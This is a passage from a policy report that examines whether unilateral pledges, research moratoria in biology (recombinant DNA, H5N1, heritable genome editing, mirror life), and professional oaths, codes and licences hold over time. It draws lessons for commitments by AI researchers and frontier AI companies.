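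In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired, without verification, if the United States did the same. Trump said the idea sounded good but never formally answered. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that Trump wanted a better agreement and that an American official raised the possibility of deploying stored warheads. According to RFE/RL, the official also argued that a treaty with only one nuclear power no longer made sense.

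Six days after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister said his country would respect the limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. Unlike the conditional promises described earlier, this one holds only while its condition stays true. Negotiators had also discussed a six-month informal understanding, which Russia confirmed and American officials did not. In March the Russian analyst Dmitry Stefanovich wrote, in an annex to Bidgood and Revill's study, that both countries seemed to be informally observing the limits.

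What has happened since is much less clear. In November Russia and its allies expressed regret that Russia's proposal to preserve New START's status quo had come to nothing, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026). Eight days later Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but did not promise limits. Putin said that their declaration would not force countries to comply (Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)). Trump wants China in the next treaty. China has less reason to accept limits because it has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each (Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026)).

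The two countries can use satellites to count each other's missile silos and submarines, but not the warheads on each missile. Either country could therefore exceed the warhead limit for some time before the other was sure. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, warns that losing the treaty's information-sharing encourages each side to plan for the worst. The year Putin offered ends in February 2027.

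Another Russian promise of this kind has already ended. In February 2019, as the United States was leaving a treaty that banned medium-range ground-launched missiles, Russia said it would not deploy any until American ones appeared in the same region. The United States had accused Russia of violating the treaty and showed no interest in discussing the offer for about three years. Russia ended the moratorium in August 2025. Stefanovich thinks the moratorium slowed the arms race in Europe a little, but acknowledges the argument that Russia lacked the capacity to build many of the missiles anyway.

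### UNIDIR's conclusions

In a study published in August 2026, Bidgood and Revill compare Nixon's renunciation, Gorbachev's first moratorium and the 1991 initiatives, and draw eight conclusions. Governments often act alone because a problem is urgent or because joint action is out of reach. They then struggle to convince rivals that they are sincere, and how they announce the commitment can affect whether rivals believe them. Gorbachev wrote to Reagan only a day before going public, which looked like propaganda, while Bush had an envoy brief Gorbachev and then telephoned him before going on television. A response may take years and may not be the one the government hoped for. The other four conclusions are that the result depends on how far weapons programmes have progressed, domestic politics, relations between the countries, and the leaders themselves.

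Bidgood and Revill recommend that a government tell its rivals privately first and describe exactly what its promise covers. If it wants others to reciprocate, it should choose steps that require sacrifice and are hard to reverse, and show publicly that it has carried them out. They doubt that nuclear initiatives would get much response now, because the nuclear powers are modernising their arsenals, but they expect better opportunities when that work slows.

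The study's advice about steps that require sacrifice fits poorly with its cases. Nixon and Bush mostly gave up weapons that their armed forces could do without, and both got results. Gorbachev made arguably the biggest sacrifice of the three by stopping tests for 18 months while the United States continued, and the United States turned him down. The study also deals mainly with whether rivals respond, and a promise can get an excellent response without lasting.

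### Comparing the cases

| Commitment | Specific act | Monitoring | Going back | Reciprocity | Institution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US biological weapons, 1969 | Yes, apart from the line between defence and offence | A few visits | Hard, after destroying stocks | Not required | Treaty from 1975 | Lasted |
| SALT II, 1979–86 | Yes | Satellites | Easy | Required, then disputed | Joint commission | Ended after 7 years |
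| Soviet testing halt, 1985–87 | Yes | Seismometers | Easy | Refused | None | Ended after 18 months |
| Destroying tactical weapons, 1991 | Types and fractions, no totals | Almost none | Hard | Yes | None | Mostly kept |
| Keeping naval tactical weapons in storage, 1991 | "Central storage" undefined | Little | Easy | Yes | None | Apparently kept, but now doubtful |
| Testing moratoria since the 1990s | Yes | Global sensors, except for tiny tests | Gives rivals an excuse to test | Yes | Monitoring network; treaty not in force | Lasted, under strain |
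| New START limits since February 2026 | Yes | Good for missiles, poor for warheads | Easy | Russia requires it | None | Unclear |

Specific wording and good monitoring didn't make these commitments last. SALT II and the Soviet testing halt had both, and they are the two that clearly ended. But everyone could see when they ended, whereas people still argue about whether Russia kept its 1991 promises.

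How hard a commitment is to reverse better predicts whether it lasts. A country that has destroyed warheads can return to the old number only by building new ones, which takes years and which others may well notice. Reciprocity seems to matter most when a commitment is easy to reverse. Both commitments that ended were easy to reverse, and in each case one side had refused to join or had accused the other of cheating. The testing moratoria have been widely reciprocated and have lasted without a treaty in force.

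Seven cases can't establish much, and these are famous ones, so the table probably leaves out many promises that governments quietly forgot.

### Weapons nobody wanted

The difficulty of going back may also matter less than it appears to, because governments prefer to destroy weapons they no longer want. American commanders already considered nuclear artillery troublesome and largely obsolete. The Russian parliamentarian Alexei Arbatov said in 1999 that the tactical weapons Gorbachev and Yeltsin promised to dismantle would have become obsolete and been scrapped anyway. The same selection effect applies to the biological weapons renunciation.

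The initiatives probably still had some effect. They made the cuts faster and gave the newly independent republics a reason to hand over their weapons, since Russia had promised to destroy many of them. But decades without nuclear artillery are weak evidence that a promise can stop a government from doing something it wants to do.

SALT II ended after seven years, but it is arguably better evidence that a political commitment can bind than half a century without germ weapons. Reagan disliked the treaty and still gave up a working submarine to stay within its limits, and durability means keeping a promise even when that requires a sacrifice. The American testing moratorium has arguably bound the country too, since it has survived several presidents and some officials who wanted to test. The promise about naval weapons was easy to keep for three decades, and will face its first serious challenge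 when the new cruise missile is ready.

### How far this applies to researchers

Arms control usually involves very few parties. If the United States resumes nuclear testing, Russia and China will notice and may follow, so each country has a strong reason not to go first. An AI researcher at a company with 5,000 employees can expect much less influence over colleagues' decisions. Arms control is a closer comparison for the few companies at the frontier.

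States can also watch one another with satellites and seismometers. AI training runs are harder to monitor this way than missile silos, which are large and fixed in place, because a training run looks much like any other work in a data centre.

Governments also have lasting bureaucracies that can keep carrying out a pledge, while a researcher who loses interest in one has no department to continue the work. American staff kept dismantling warheads until 2003, under three presidents, because they had a budget and a list to work through. The Russian department responsible for nuclear storage apparently kept carrying out the promise after the foreign ministry had disavowed it.

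Researchers also have less to destroy. A laboratory can get rid of samples or equipment, but researchers can't get rid of what they know about training AI models. The nearest equivalent is to work in another field for long enough that going back would be difficult, which is a much bigger commitment than signing a pledge.

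## Research moratoria taken up by funders and governments

American staff kept dismantling warheads for twelve years after Bush's speech because they had a budget and a list. An institution can give scientists' promises the same kind of support by taking over those promises. In a research moratorium, scientists stop a line of experiments until somebody has assessed the danger. The table compares four moratoria from biology.

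| | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | H5N1 flu, 2012 | Heritable genome editing, 2015 | Mirror life, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who stopped | 11 scientists in the US, who asked everyone else to join them | 39 flu researchers | Nobody by name | A small field, after a warning by 38 scientists |
| What | Two kinds of gene-splicing experiment | Making the virus spread more easily between mammals | Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo | Creating mirror-image bacteria |
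| For how long | 7 months | 60 days, extended to a year | No term | No term; 2 years so far |
| Until when | Better evidence or safer methods | Governments had time to discuss it | It was safe and society broadly agreed | Compelling evidence that the danger isn't extraordinary |
| Who took over | The main US funder | US funders and other governments | US Congress; Chinese criminal law, too late | US government funders and some others |
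| How it ended | Guidelines replaced it | The signers lifted it | A scientist ignored it in 2018 | It hasn't |

### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar

By 1973 biologists could splice DNA from one organism into DNA from another, and they called the result recombinant DNA. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter saying they would put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. They asked scientists everywhere to do the same, and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American biomedical research, to write guidelines.

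Berg later wrote that everyone observed the moratorium. He was not a neutral judge, but his claim is plausible because few laboratories could do such work and the promise only had to hold for seven months. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk, such as using weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. A few experiments stayed off limits. NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976.

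Any institution that receives NIH funding and works with recombinant DNA must follow the guidelines as a condition of that funding (NIH, 2026). It must register a biosafety committee and report serious accidents and violations within 30 days. The rules therefore applied even to graduate students who had never heard of Berg's letter. NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978, as fears about the research faded, but they are still in force. In August 2026 the agency proposed replacing them with a policy that covers all biohazards (NIH, *Request for Comment*, 2026).

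### The H5N1 pause

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but it has killed about half of those known to have caught it. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. An American advisory board asked the journals to leave out the details of the work. On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 others announced that they would stop such experiments for 60 days.

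In January 2012, influenza researchers pledged to pause work on making H5N1 bird flu more transmissible in mammals for 60 days. They extended the pause because governments were still debating how to regulate the work. In March, the US biosecurity advisory board reversed its advice to withhold details from two papers on the subject, and both were published by June. The signers ended the pause in January 2013 for countries that had settled their rules. Researchers with US funding had to wait, and the US government announced a review process for their grants the following month.

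The funding restrictions soon went much further than the pledge. In October 2014, after several accidents in federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for experiments that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. In December 2017 it replaced the halt with case-by-case review. After the Covid-19 pandemic, which some people blame on a laboratory, President Trump ordered another halt in 2025. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) now bars federal money for seven kinds of "dangerous gain-of-function" research on any biological agent.

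Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 are still on hold, and that about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, said the policy could prove too lax or too strict. The American Society for Microbiology objected more strongly, warning that the ban would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

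The pandemic did far more than the 39 flu researchers to bring all this about. But their experience is a warning to anyone who hopes an institution will take over a pledge, because the institution can change the terms and the signers can no longer end the restraint by announcing that it is over.

### Heritable genome editing

Editing the genes of an embryo can change the genes of all its descendants. In March 2015, soon after a cheap and precise editing method called CRISPR became widely available, two groups of scientists urged researchers not to use it to make babies. That December, the organisers of an international summit in Washington called it irresponsible to proceed until the safety problems were solved and society broadly agreed. These statements were mostly petitions asking everyone to hold back, and hardly anyone who signed was planning to make a baby from an edited embryo.

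In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. He had not signed the statements, so he did not breach a pledge in this report's sense. Chinese guidelines had banned the procedure since 2003 but carried no criminal penalty. Investigators found that he had raised the money himself and that someone had forged the ethics approval. A court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and in 2021 China made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime.

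The United States government acted earlier. Since December 2015, Congress has used its spending bills to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Private companies can still pay for laboratory work. In 2025 the start-up Preventive announced it had raised about $30 million for research on heritable editing, but it can't legally run such a trial in the United States while the ban lasts.

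### Mirror life

Many of life's molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things use mostly one form of each. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of the opposite forms. Immune systems, antibiotics and the viruses that prey on bacteria might all fail to stop it.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned about mirror bacteria in the journal *Science*. The accompanying 299-page report called for scientists to pause the work and for funders to commit to not supporting it, according to the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025). Several of the scientists had once hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves. They concluded that nobody should unless compelling evidence emerged that the organisms would not be extraordinarily dangerous, according to a press release from JCVI, an American genomics institute.

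Kate Adamala, one of the scientists who gave up the goal of making mirror cells, said that virtually everyone who had been interested in making them agreed not to (Slashdot, *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*). No group was known to be trying as of July 2026 (Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*).

This is a remarkable record, but most of the researchers gave up little. The forum post *Biological risk from the mirror world* describes a minor field with little funding. Mirror bacteria are probably 10 to 30 years away, and most experts see few benefits in them, as Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out. Some researchers did give up real projects, though. The US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million in 2019 to a team that wanted to build mirror cells, and Chinese and European public funders also supported related work (Ireland,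 2026, *Danger in the mirror*).

Funders have begun to take over from researchers in restricting work on mirror life. By February 2026, several American funders had said they would not pay for attempts to create it, while Britain's main public funder had only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that could be misused. In July, 19 months after the warning in *Science*, the policy on gain-of-function research classed the creation of mirror organisms as forbidden.

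International bodies have only made recommendations. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. In March 2026 the UN's scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to make mirror life was growing. According to UNU, the UN's university, the board also called in its brief for responsible policy well before mirror life becomes feasible. Huxiu reports that no government had passed a law against the research as of September. A working group convened by the Carnegie Endowment is drafting recommendations. In November, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) still described the policy discussions as emerging.

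The main dispute is about how early to stop. A ribosome is the part of a cell that makes proteins, and a mirror ribosome would make mirror proteins much more cheaply. Some of those proteins could be useful drugs, because the body breaks them down slowly. But a mirror ribosome would be a large step towards a mirror cell. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a British biosecurity expert, told Ireland that he would rather nobody built one, but could accept it if nobody ever put it into a living organism or synthetic cell. Attendees at a workshop described in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) thought mirror molecules themselves offered significant benefits and few risks.

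A September 2026 summit in Singapore was meant to build agreement on prohibiting the mirror ribosome, according to Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community*. It doesn't seem to have produced a published prohibition. Such a prohibition would be harder to uphold than the current commitment, because it would stop some scientists from doing work they want to do.

### Why resolve matters less after a takeover

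A funder can refuse to pay for an experiment that violates a voluntary moratorium, a journal can refuse to publish it, and an ethics board can refuse permission. Once they do, researchers have reasons to comply even if they no longer care about the moratorium or never agreed to it.

The July 2026 policy shows how much power a funder can have over researchers. They must state in writing whether their proposed work is of a forbidden or doubtful kind, and a government board may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. Someone who breaks the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Suppose a laboratory receives $2 million a year from the government and could gain $300,000 from a forbidden side project. A five-year ban would cost it $10 million, so even a 5% chance of being caught and banned means an expected loss of $500,000, which is more than the project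 is worth. A laboratory with no federal money doesn't face this loss.

Each institution has a different blind spot.

| Institution | What it controls | What it can't reach |
|---|---|---|
| Funder | Money, including for the researcher's other work | People who pay their own way |
| Journal | Publication and the credit that comes with it | Secret work, preprints, and experiments already done |
| Ethics or biosafety board | Permission to start | Forged approvals and places without a board |
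| National government | Whatever its laws cover | Other countries |

He Jiankui got past the first three. Journals refused to publish his work, but by then the twins had been born. The prospect of refusal would have deterred him only if he had expected it and cared about it. Journals are a stronger deterrent when researchers mainly want credit, as with the fission papers that American editors began holding back in 1940.

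National borders limit funders less than they limit legislators. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on patients in Israel and Italy without his university's approval. His funding came from the United States, so he lost federal grants over it even though the patients were abroad.

Privately funded research is harder to restrict. The July policy requires institutions with federal funding to report privately funded gain-of-function work, but only "strongly encourages" those without it to follow similar procedures, and it acknowledges that stopping all such work would take a new law. American rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA have the same gap, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Private funders can partly close the gap by signing NTI's *Bio Funders Compact*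 (2024), which commits them to reviewing the safety of the research they support. NTI has suggested using the compact against mirror life, but signing is voluntary, so a billionaire who wants to fund a mirror cell can decline.

### Did moratoria keep the public out?

Critics have complained since 1975 that Asilomar let scientists regulate themselves. The organisers invited few outsiders and left biological weapons and the ethics of genetically altering people off the agenda. Senator Edward Kennedy objected that the scientists were making public policy in private. In 1977 members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to regulate the research, but many scientists lobbied against them and none passed. NIH, which also funded the research and wanted it to succeed, kept control of the guidelines.

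Defenders reply that the scientists raised the alarm themselves, when hardly anyone else understood the work well enough to do so. NIH could also relax its rules within a few years when the experiments turned out to be much safer than people had feared, while Congress might have left a mistaken law in place for decades. The public also had some say. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some recombinant DNA research at Harvard and MIT, and then wrote its own rules.

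The critics seem right about the lobbying and the defenders about the outcome, though the judgment about the outcome relies partly on hindsight, since nobody at Asilomar knew that the experiments would prove safe. The wish to avoid legislation may have helped the moratorium to work, because one reckless laboratory could have led Congress to impose rules on all of them. The criticism does not fit mirror life well. After nearly 100 scientists and ethicists met in Paris in June 2025, the host institution reported that many felt self-regulation was not enough.

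The essay *Mirror Life* makes almost the opposite complaint, that calls for moratoria have shaped policy long after the panic passed, even though the predicted disasters never happened. The suspended tuberculosis projects are a better example of this than recombinant DNA, because NIH loosened its recombinant DNA rules so quickly.

### Who could play the funder's part in AI

When biologists stopped their research, their main funder didn't lose money. AI researchers at frontier companies, by contrast, work for the organisation that pays for the experiments, owns the results and loses revenue if the work pauses. Public funders could attach conditions to university researchers' grants, but those grants don't pay for the largest models.

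Governments are the strongest candidate to take the funder's place. They can pass laws that bind private companies, as California did by requiring large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, and they can refuse to buy from a company that breaks a rule. They could also turn a researchers' promise into law, for example by banning the training of very large models without outside tests. But unlike mirror bacteria, powerful AI is something governments want for their armies and economies, and each worries about what the others will do.

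Compute providers rent out the chips that every developer needs for training. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, on chips that each manage 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would take about 29,000 chips to finish in 100 days. No provider could overlook a customer of that size, and it could demand proof of safety tests before switching the chips on. However, Google, Microsoft and Amazon are among the largest providers, and all of them develop AI or invest in companies that do. Some developers also have their own data centres. Government rules enforced through providers would probably work better than voluntary action by the providers themselves.

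Like journals, the main machine learning conferences could reject papers that describe forbidden work. This might well sway a doctoral student who needs publications to get a job, but it would hardly affect a frontier company, which keeps many of its most valuable methods secret.

Insurers could charge careless companies more or refuse to cover them. This works for ordinary accidents, but an insurer's interest stops at the most it has agreed to pay. If a policy is capped at $1 billion and the yearly chance of a disaster is 0.1%, the insurer expects to pay $1 million a year, whether the disaster would cost society $1 billion or $1 trillion. Large companies can also go without insurance unless a law requires it. (A licensing body could forbid people to practise, but AI researchers don't need a licence.)

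AI researchers who wanted a government to take over their moratorium could follow the example of Berg's letter, which asked a particular agency to do a specific job. They could promise to stop one kind of training for six months while a named regulator wrote rules for it. Six months is short enough for many people to keep their word, and it would give the regulator a deadline. If the regulator did nothing, the signers would have to decide, under pressure from their employers to resume work, whether to extend the pause as the flu researchers did.

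## Professional codes, licences and oaths

Doctors, lawyers and some engineers need a licence to practise, and the body that grants it can revoke it. AI researchers don't need one, so a researcher who breaks a promise about safety can keep working. Some people want to change this by introducing an oath, a professional code or a licence for AI researchers.

### What each can take away

| | What it is | What someone who breaks it can lose |
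|---|---|---|
| Oath | A solemn promise to behave in a certain way | Self-respect and other people's good opinion |
| Code of ethics | A profession's written standards | The same, unless an employer or court uses the code to judge conduct |
| Membership discipline | An association's power over people who chose to join | Membership |
| State licence | Legal permission to do certain work | The right to do that work |

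In the first section's model, an oath relies mostly on I, the discomfort of breaking one's word, while a licence adds a large S, the penalty if others find out. Like a deposit, a licence gives researchers something to lose, but they don't have to pay it in advance. For example, a researcher who earns $1 million a year at a frontier company and could earn $250,000 elsewhere would lose $2.25 million if banned from frontier work for three years.

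### Engineers and public safety

American engineers get their licences from state boards. Their codes typically require them to put public safety first, and an engineer whose employer overrules a safety warning is supposed to tell the client or the authorities.

In 1981 two walkways collapsed in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City and killed 114 people. A change to the design had doubled the load on a crucial connection, and the engineers responsible had approved the drawings. Prosecutors found no evidence of a crime, but Missouri's licensing board revoked two engineers' licences for gross negligence. The board could do this because the law required a licensed engineer to take responsibility for the building.

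Most American engineers don't have a licence. Many states exempt people who design products for a manufacturer, on the theory that the company is responsible for what it sells. AI researchers at large companies are in much the same position.

### Doctors and executions

Since 1980, the American Medical Association has told doctors not to take part in executions. It can at most expel a doctor who does, and many American doctors never joined. State medical boards can take away a doctor's licence, but no board is known to have disciplined anyone for taking part in an execution.

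In 2007 North Carolina's medical board warned doctors that they could face discipline for doing anything at an execution beyond being present. The state's prison department sued, and in 2009 the state's highest court ruled that the board couldn't punish doctors for work that state law required a doctor to do. Other states have passed laws that shield doctors from their boards or keep the names of execution team members secret. In the model's terms, shielding doctors removes S and secrecy reduces p.

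In 2010 the American Board of Anesthesiology, a private body, made a more credible threat when it announced that it could revoke the certification of anaesthetists who took part in executions. Many hospitals require this certificate, so an anaesthetist could lose most of their ordinary work over a single execution, whatever the state's position. It isn't clear that the board has ever carried out the threat.

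Licensing would probably do little to hold AI researchers to a promise to refuse work that their government wants done, because a state is unlikely to revoke a researcher's licence for helping its own army.

### Psychologists and interrogation

After the attacks of September 2001, psychologists helped the American military and the CIA interrogate prisoners, some of whom were tortured. In 2005 a task force of the American Psychological Association (APA) concluded that psychologists could ethically take part in interrogations. Six of the task force's nine voting members had ties to the military or intelligence agencies.

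The association later hired a lawyer, David Hoffman, to investigate. He reported in 2015 that APA officials had colluded with Defense Department officials to keep the association's guidelines no stricter than the department wanted. The APA officials' main motive was to please the department, which employs many psychologists. Hoffman also found that the association had handled complaints in a way that protected psychologists accused of abuse. Several people named in the report dispute its findings, and some sued for defamation.

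The association's ethics code also had an escape clause. From 2002, psychologists could follow the law or another governing authority if they couldn't resolve a conflict between it and the code. In 2010, the APA changed the clause so that nobody could use it to justify violating human rights.

Discipline failed even in prominent cases. The APA spent about seven years on a complaint against John Leso, a psychologist who had worked at Guantánamo Bay, and closed it without charges. It had no power over James Mitchell, who helped design the CIA's interrogation programme, because he had left the association in 2006. When the Texas licensing board received a complaint against Mitchell, the APA told the board that it would have expelled a member who had done what was alleged, but the board dismissed the complaint.

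A month after Hoffman's report, the American Psychological Association's council voted almost unanimously to bar psychologists from national security interrogations. The military then cut back psychologists' work with detainees at Guantánamo. Military psychologists need a state licence, and many states use the association's code to judge them, so the new rule was probably harder to ignore than an ordinary resolution. A professional code can apparently restrain even the military, but only once the people writing the code stop trying to please military officials.

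### The Dutch bankers' oath

The Netherlands combined an oath for bank employees with a tribunal that could ban them from the industry. Since 1 April 2015, Dutch law has required banks to subject their employees to outside discipline and to make them take the bankers' oath, a promise to act with integrity. The government hoped to restore trust after the financial crisis. It let the banks organise the system, and their trade association gave the work to a foundation. *Evaluatie tuchtrecht bankmedewerkers* (Herregodts, Winter and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure and how it worked in practice.

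Suppose a bank discovers that an employee has been looking up a neighbour's account. The bank reports this to the foundation's director, who also accepts reports from customers or anyone else. The director rejects reports that lack support, don't concern an individual employee, or concern conduct more than five years old. Otherwise, the director informs the employee, collects information that the employee and the bank must provide, and usually arranges an interview.

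The director can then drop the case, offer a settlement, or take a complaint to the disciplinary committee. Settlements are for less serious cases, and the suggested fine is between €100 and €1,000. If the director refuses to bring a complaint, whoever made the report has 14 days to ask the committee's chair to review the decision.

Three to five committee members hear the complaint in private. The employee has a month to reply in writing and can bring a lawyer. The committee can order training, issue a reprimand, impose a fine of up to €25,000, or ban the employee from banking for up to three years. Either side can appeal. The foundation can publish the ruling without the employee's name, and records any sanction in a register that banks can check when they hire. The entry normally stays for three years, or for three years after a ban ends.

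| Dutch banking discipline, 2015–2023 | Number |
|---|---|
| Reports from banks | 391 |
| Reports from customers and others | 905 |
| Final rulings by the committee | 214 |
| Rulings from one affair, in which staff copied customers' signatures | 76 |
| Other published rulings | 141 |
| Complaints upheld in those 141, at least in part | 131 |
| Bans in those 141 | 101 |

(The last figures come from a count of published rulings, which is slightly higher than the foundation's own.)

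The tribunal was willing to punish people, but it depended on the banks to report them. Banks made 95% of the reports that led to complaints. If they also made 95% of the reports that led to rulings, about half of the banks' reports ended in a ruling, compared with about 1% of everyone else's. One large bank had reported 215 cases and another only 5, so an employee's chance of facing the tribunal depended a lot on where they worked.

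Most of the cases were simple. In 42 of the 141 rulings, the employee had looked at customers' data without a business reason, and in 114 the employee no longer worked at the bank. The tribunal's main practical effect was therefore to stop people who had already left one bank from joining another. This is useful, but people had expected something different after a crisis caused largely by the decisions of banks' leaders.

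The tribunal did sanction a chief executive once. In 2018 ING, a large Dutch bank, proposed a big pay rise for its chief executive, Ralph Hamers, and a former official of the banks' trade association complained. After five years the case led to reprimands for Hamers and two others, according to Human Rights in Finance.EU's *Het bancaire tuchtrecht kan opgeheven* (2026). According to the ruling quoted there, staff who follow internal policy are unlikely to face sanctions, but those responsible for the policy can. The same rule makes sense for AI companies, since junior researchers rarely decide which safety tests a model has to pass.

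Herregodts and colleagues concluded that the system had done little to correct behaviour or teach bankers what the oath required. Half of the bank employees they surveyed didn't know the tribunal existed or didn't know what it involved, and 74% didn't know its rulings. Public trust in Dutch banks rose from 26% in 2014 to 59% in 2024, but regulation also changed a great deal over that period, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to the tribunal.

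The tribunal is now closing. In April 2026 its judges partly stopped work over a proposal by the banks to weaken the rules further, and on 25 September the foundation announced that it would end its agreement with the banks' association from 1 October 2027. It complained that banks hardly ever reported managers or current employees (Nieuws.nl, *Stichting achter tuchtrecht voor banken stopt*, 2026). The foundation asked the finance minister for an independent replacement, but the minister declined and wants to give the banks' own plan a chance first (Nieuws.nl, *Heinen komt niet met eigen alternatief voor tuchtrecht banken*, 2026).

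Human Rights in Finance.EU, a campaign group whose own complaints the tribunal rejected, wants the system abolished. It points out that ABN AMRO, another large Dutch bank, knowingly broke a legal ban on bonuses despite its executives' oaths, and that the central bank was able to fine it. It also argues that Dutch finance is too small to supply independent judges because everybody knows everybody, a problem that frontier AI shares.

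### Whether oaths change conduct by themselves

For *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice*, Weitzel and Kirchler (2022) sent professional auditors to 201 Dutch financial advisers with a request that set the customer's interests against the bank's. Advisers were less likely to put the bank's interests first when the auditor mentioned the oath. The study's registered plan, *Moral nudges and financial advice*, also included a group that heard an ethical reminder unrelated to the oath and one that heard no reminder.

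This is encouraging, but the law already required every adviser to take the oath, so the experiment tested a reminder rather than the oath. In ordinary life, few customers bring it up. The effect was also smaller than Dutch regulators had predicted, according to an earlier version of the paper (Weitzel and Kirchler, 2021).

A much larger experiment, by Janis Zickfeld and colleagues, tested 21 honesty oaths on about 21,500 people in a tax game with real money. Ten of the oaths increased compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. An oath can therefore make people somewhat more honest a few minutes after they take it, when the sums are small. The experiment did not test whether an oath still affects someone three years later, with millions of dollars in shares at stake.

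Who knows about the oath also matters. In *Why do oaths work?*, Kingsuwankul, Tergiman and Villeval (2023) used a laboratory game between advisers and investors to separate how much advisers keep an oath because of how they look to the investor, to an audience and to themselves. Researchers who swear to benefit humanity have no particular investor to answer to, so their motives would mostly be how they look to an audience and to themselves. Renewing the oath each year in front of colleagues would provide an audience and also serve as the reminder that the Dutch advisers responded to.

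### Why computing has no equivalent

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest society of computer scientists, tells members in its code of ethics to avoid harm and report risks. It can expel members who break the code, but they can still write software for anyone. The ACM doesn't seem to publish a full record of its cases, and its best-known sanctions are for plagiarism or cheating in peer review, not harmful software.

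The ACM's code of ethics may have little effect on decisions. Andrew McNamara and colleagues gave 63 students and 105 professional developers ethical dilemmas from software work, after telling some of them to consider the code. This group's answers didn't differ significantly from those of people who hadn't seen it. Reading a code once is a weak intervention, but many ACM members probably do no more than that.

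Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998. The ACM opposed licensing the following year, arguing that it was premature and wouldn't make software more reliable. Software engineers didn't agree on what someone needed to know to be competent, and the general engineering exam covered subjects such as thermodynamics that most of them never use. Critics also feared that a licence would give the public false confidence.

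Other states went ahead anyway. C+S Engineer's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering* reported that NCEES, the national council that writes engineering exams, agreed to develop one for software after ten licensing boards wrote letters of support. NCEES first offered the exam in 2013. It attracted 81 candidates over five sittings, and in 2018 the council decided to drop it. The last sitting was in April 2019.

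In April 2017, the software exam had 15 first-time takers, compared with 317 for the chemical engineering exam. Tim Miller, the council's director of exam services, told the engineers' society magazine (NSPE (2018)) that it is hard to get people to take an exam if the boards aren't regulating the profession. Nearly all software jobs were open to people without a licence, so there was little reason to study for one. This is good evidence that a voluntary licence will fail, though it does little to show that software engineers can't be licensed.

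### Proposals for AI researchers

In 2018, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni published a version of doctors' Hippocratic oath for AI practitioners. BCS, Britain's professional body for computing, went further in 2024 and recommended that people in high-stakes AI roles should be registered professionals who meet independent ethical standards. Perhaps the most ambitious proposal is in the law professor Chinmayi Sharma's article *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, under which AI engineers would need approved training and a licence, and could be sued for malpractice.

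The best argument for licensing is that it would protect people who refuse an order. Today an employer can give refused work to someone else, which is one reason staff at Google DeepMind want a union to negotiate a right to refuse. If the law reserved the work for licence holders, the replacement would have the same duty and could also lose their licence.

Licence holders' refusals offer limited protection, because a company needs only one of them to agree to a dangerous request. Suppose a company employs 20 licence holders, and each would independently refuse with a probability of 95%. The chance that all 20 refuse is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the company has a 64% chance of finding someone who agrees. To strengthen the protection, the law would have to make companies record every refusal and show the record to the regulator and to the next person they ask. Few people would want to sign after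 seeing that three colleagues had refused.

Opponents say that licences keep people out, and many important contributors to AI are immigrants, students or self-taught programmers. The economists Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger estimated that licensing raises American workers' pay by about 18%, which benefits people who have a licence and hurts those who can't get one. Licensing boards can also overreach. Oregon's engineering board fined Mats Järlström, who had an engineering degree, $500 for practising engineering without a licence after he criticised the timing of traffic lights. A court later ruled for him on free speech grounds. An AI board that acted the same way could silence outsiders who notice dangers.

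The standards would also be vague. Engineers know fairly well how much load a steel rod can take, while AI researchers still disagree about whether a model is dangerous even after testing it. A tribunal might respond as the Dutch one did and deal mainly with obvious misconduct, such as faking a test result, and that would still have some value.

Large companies might also capture the system. They employ most of the experts who would write the rules, and they can easily afford training and paperwork that would burden a small rival. The APA's experience shows the danger of a profession depending on a powerful employer.

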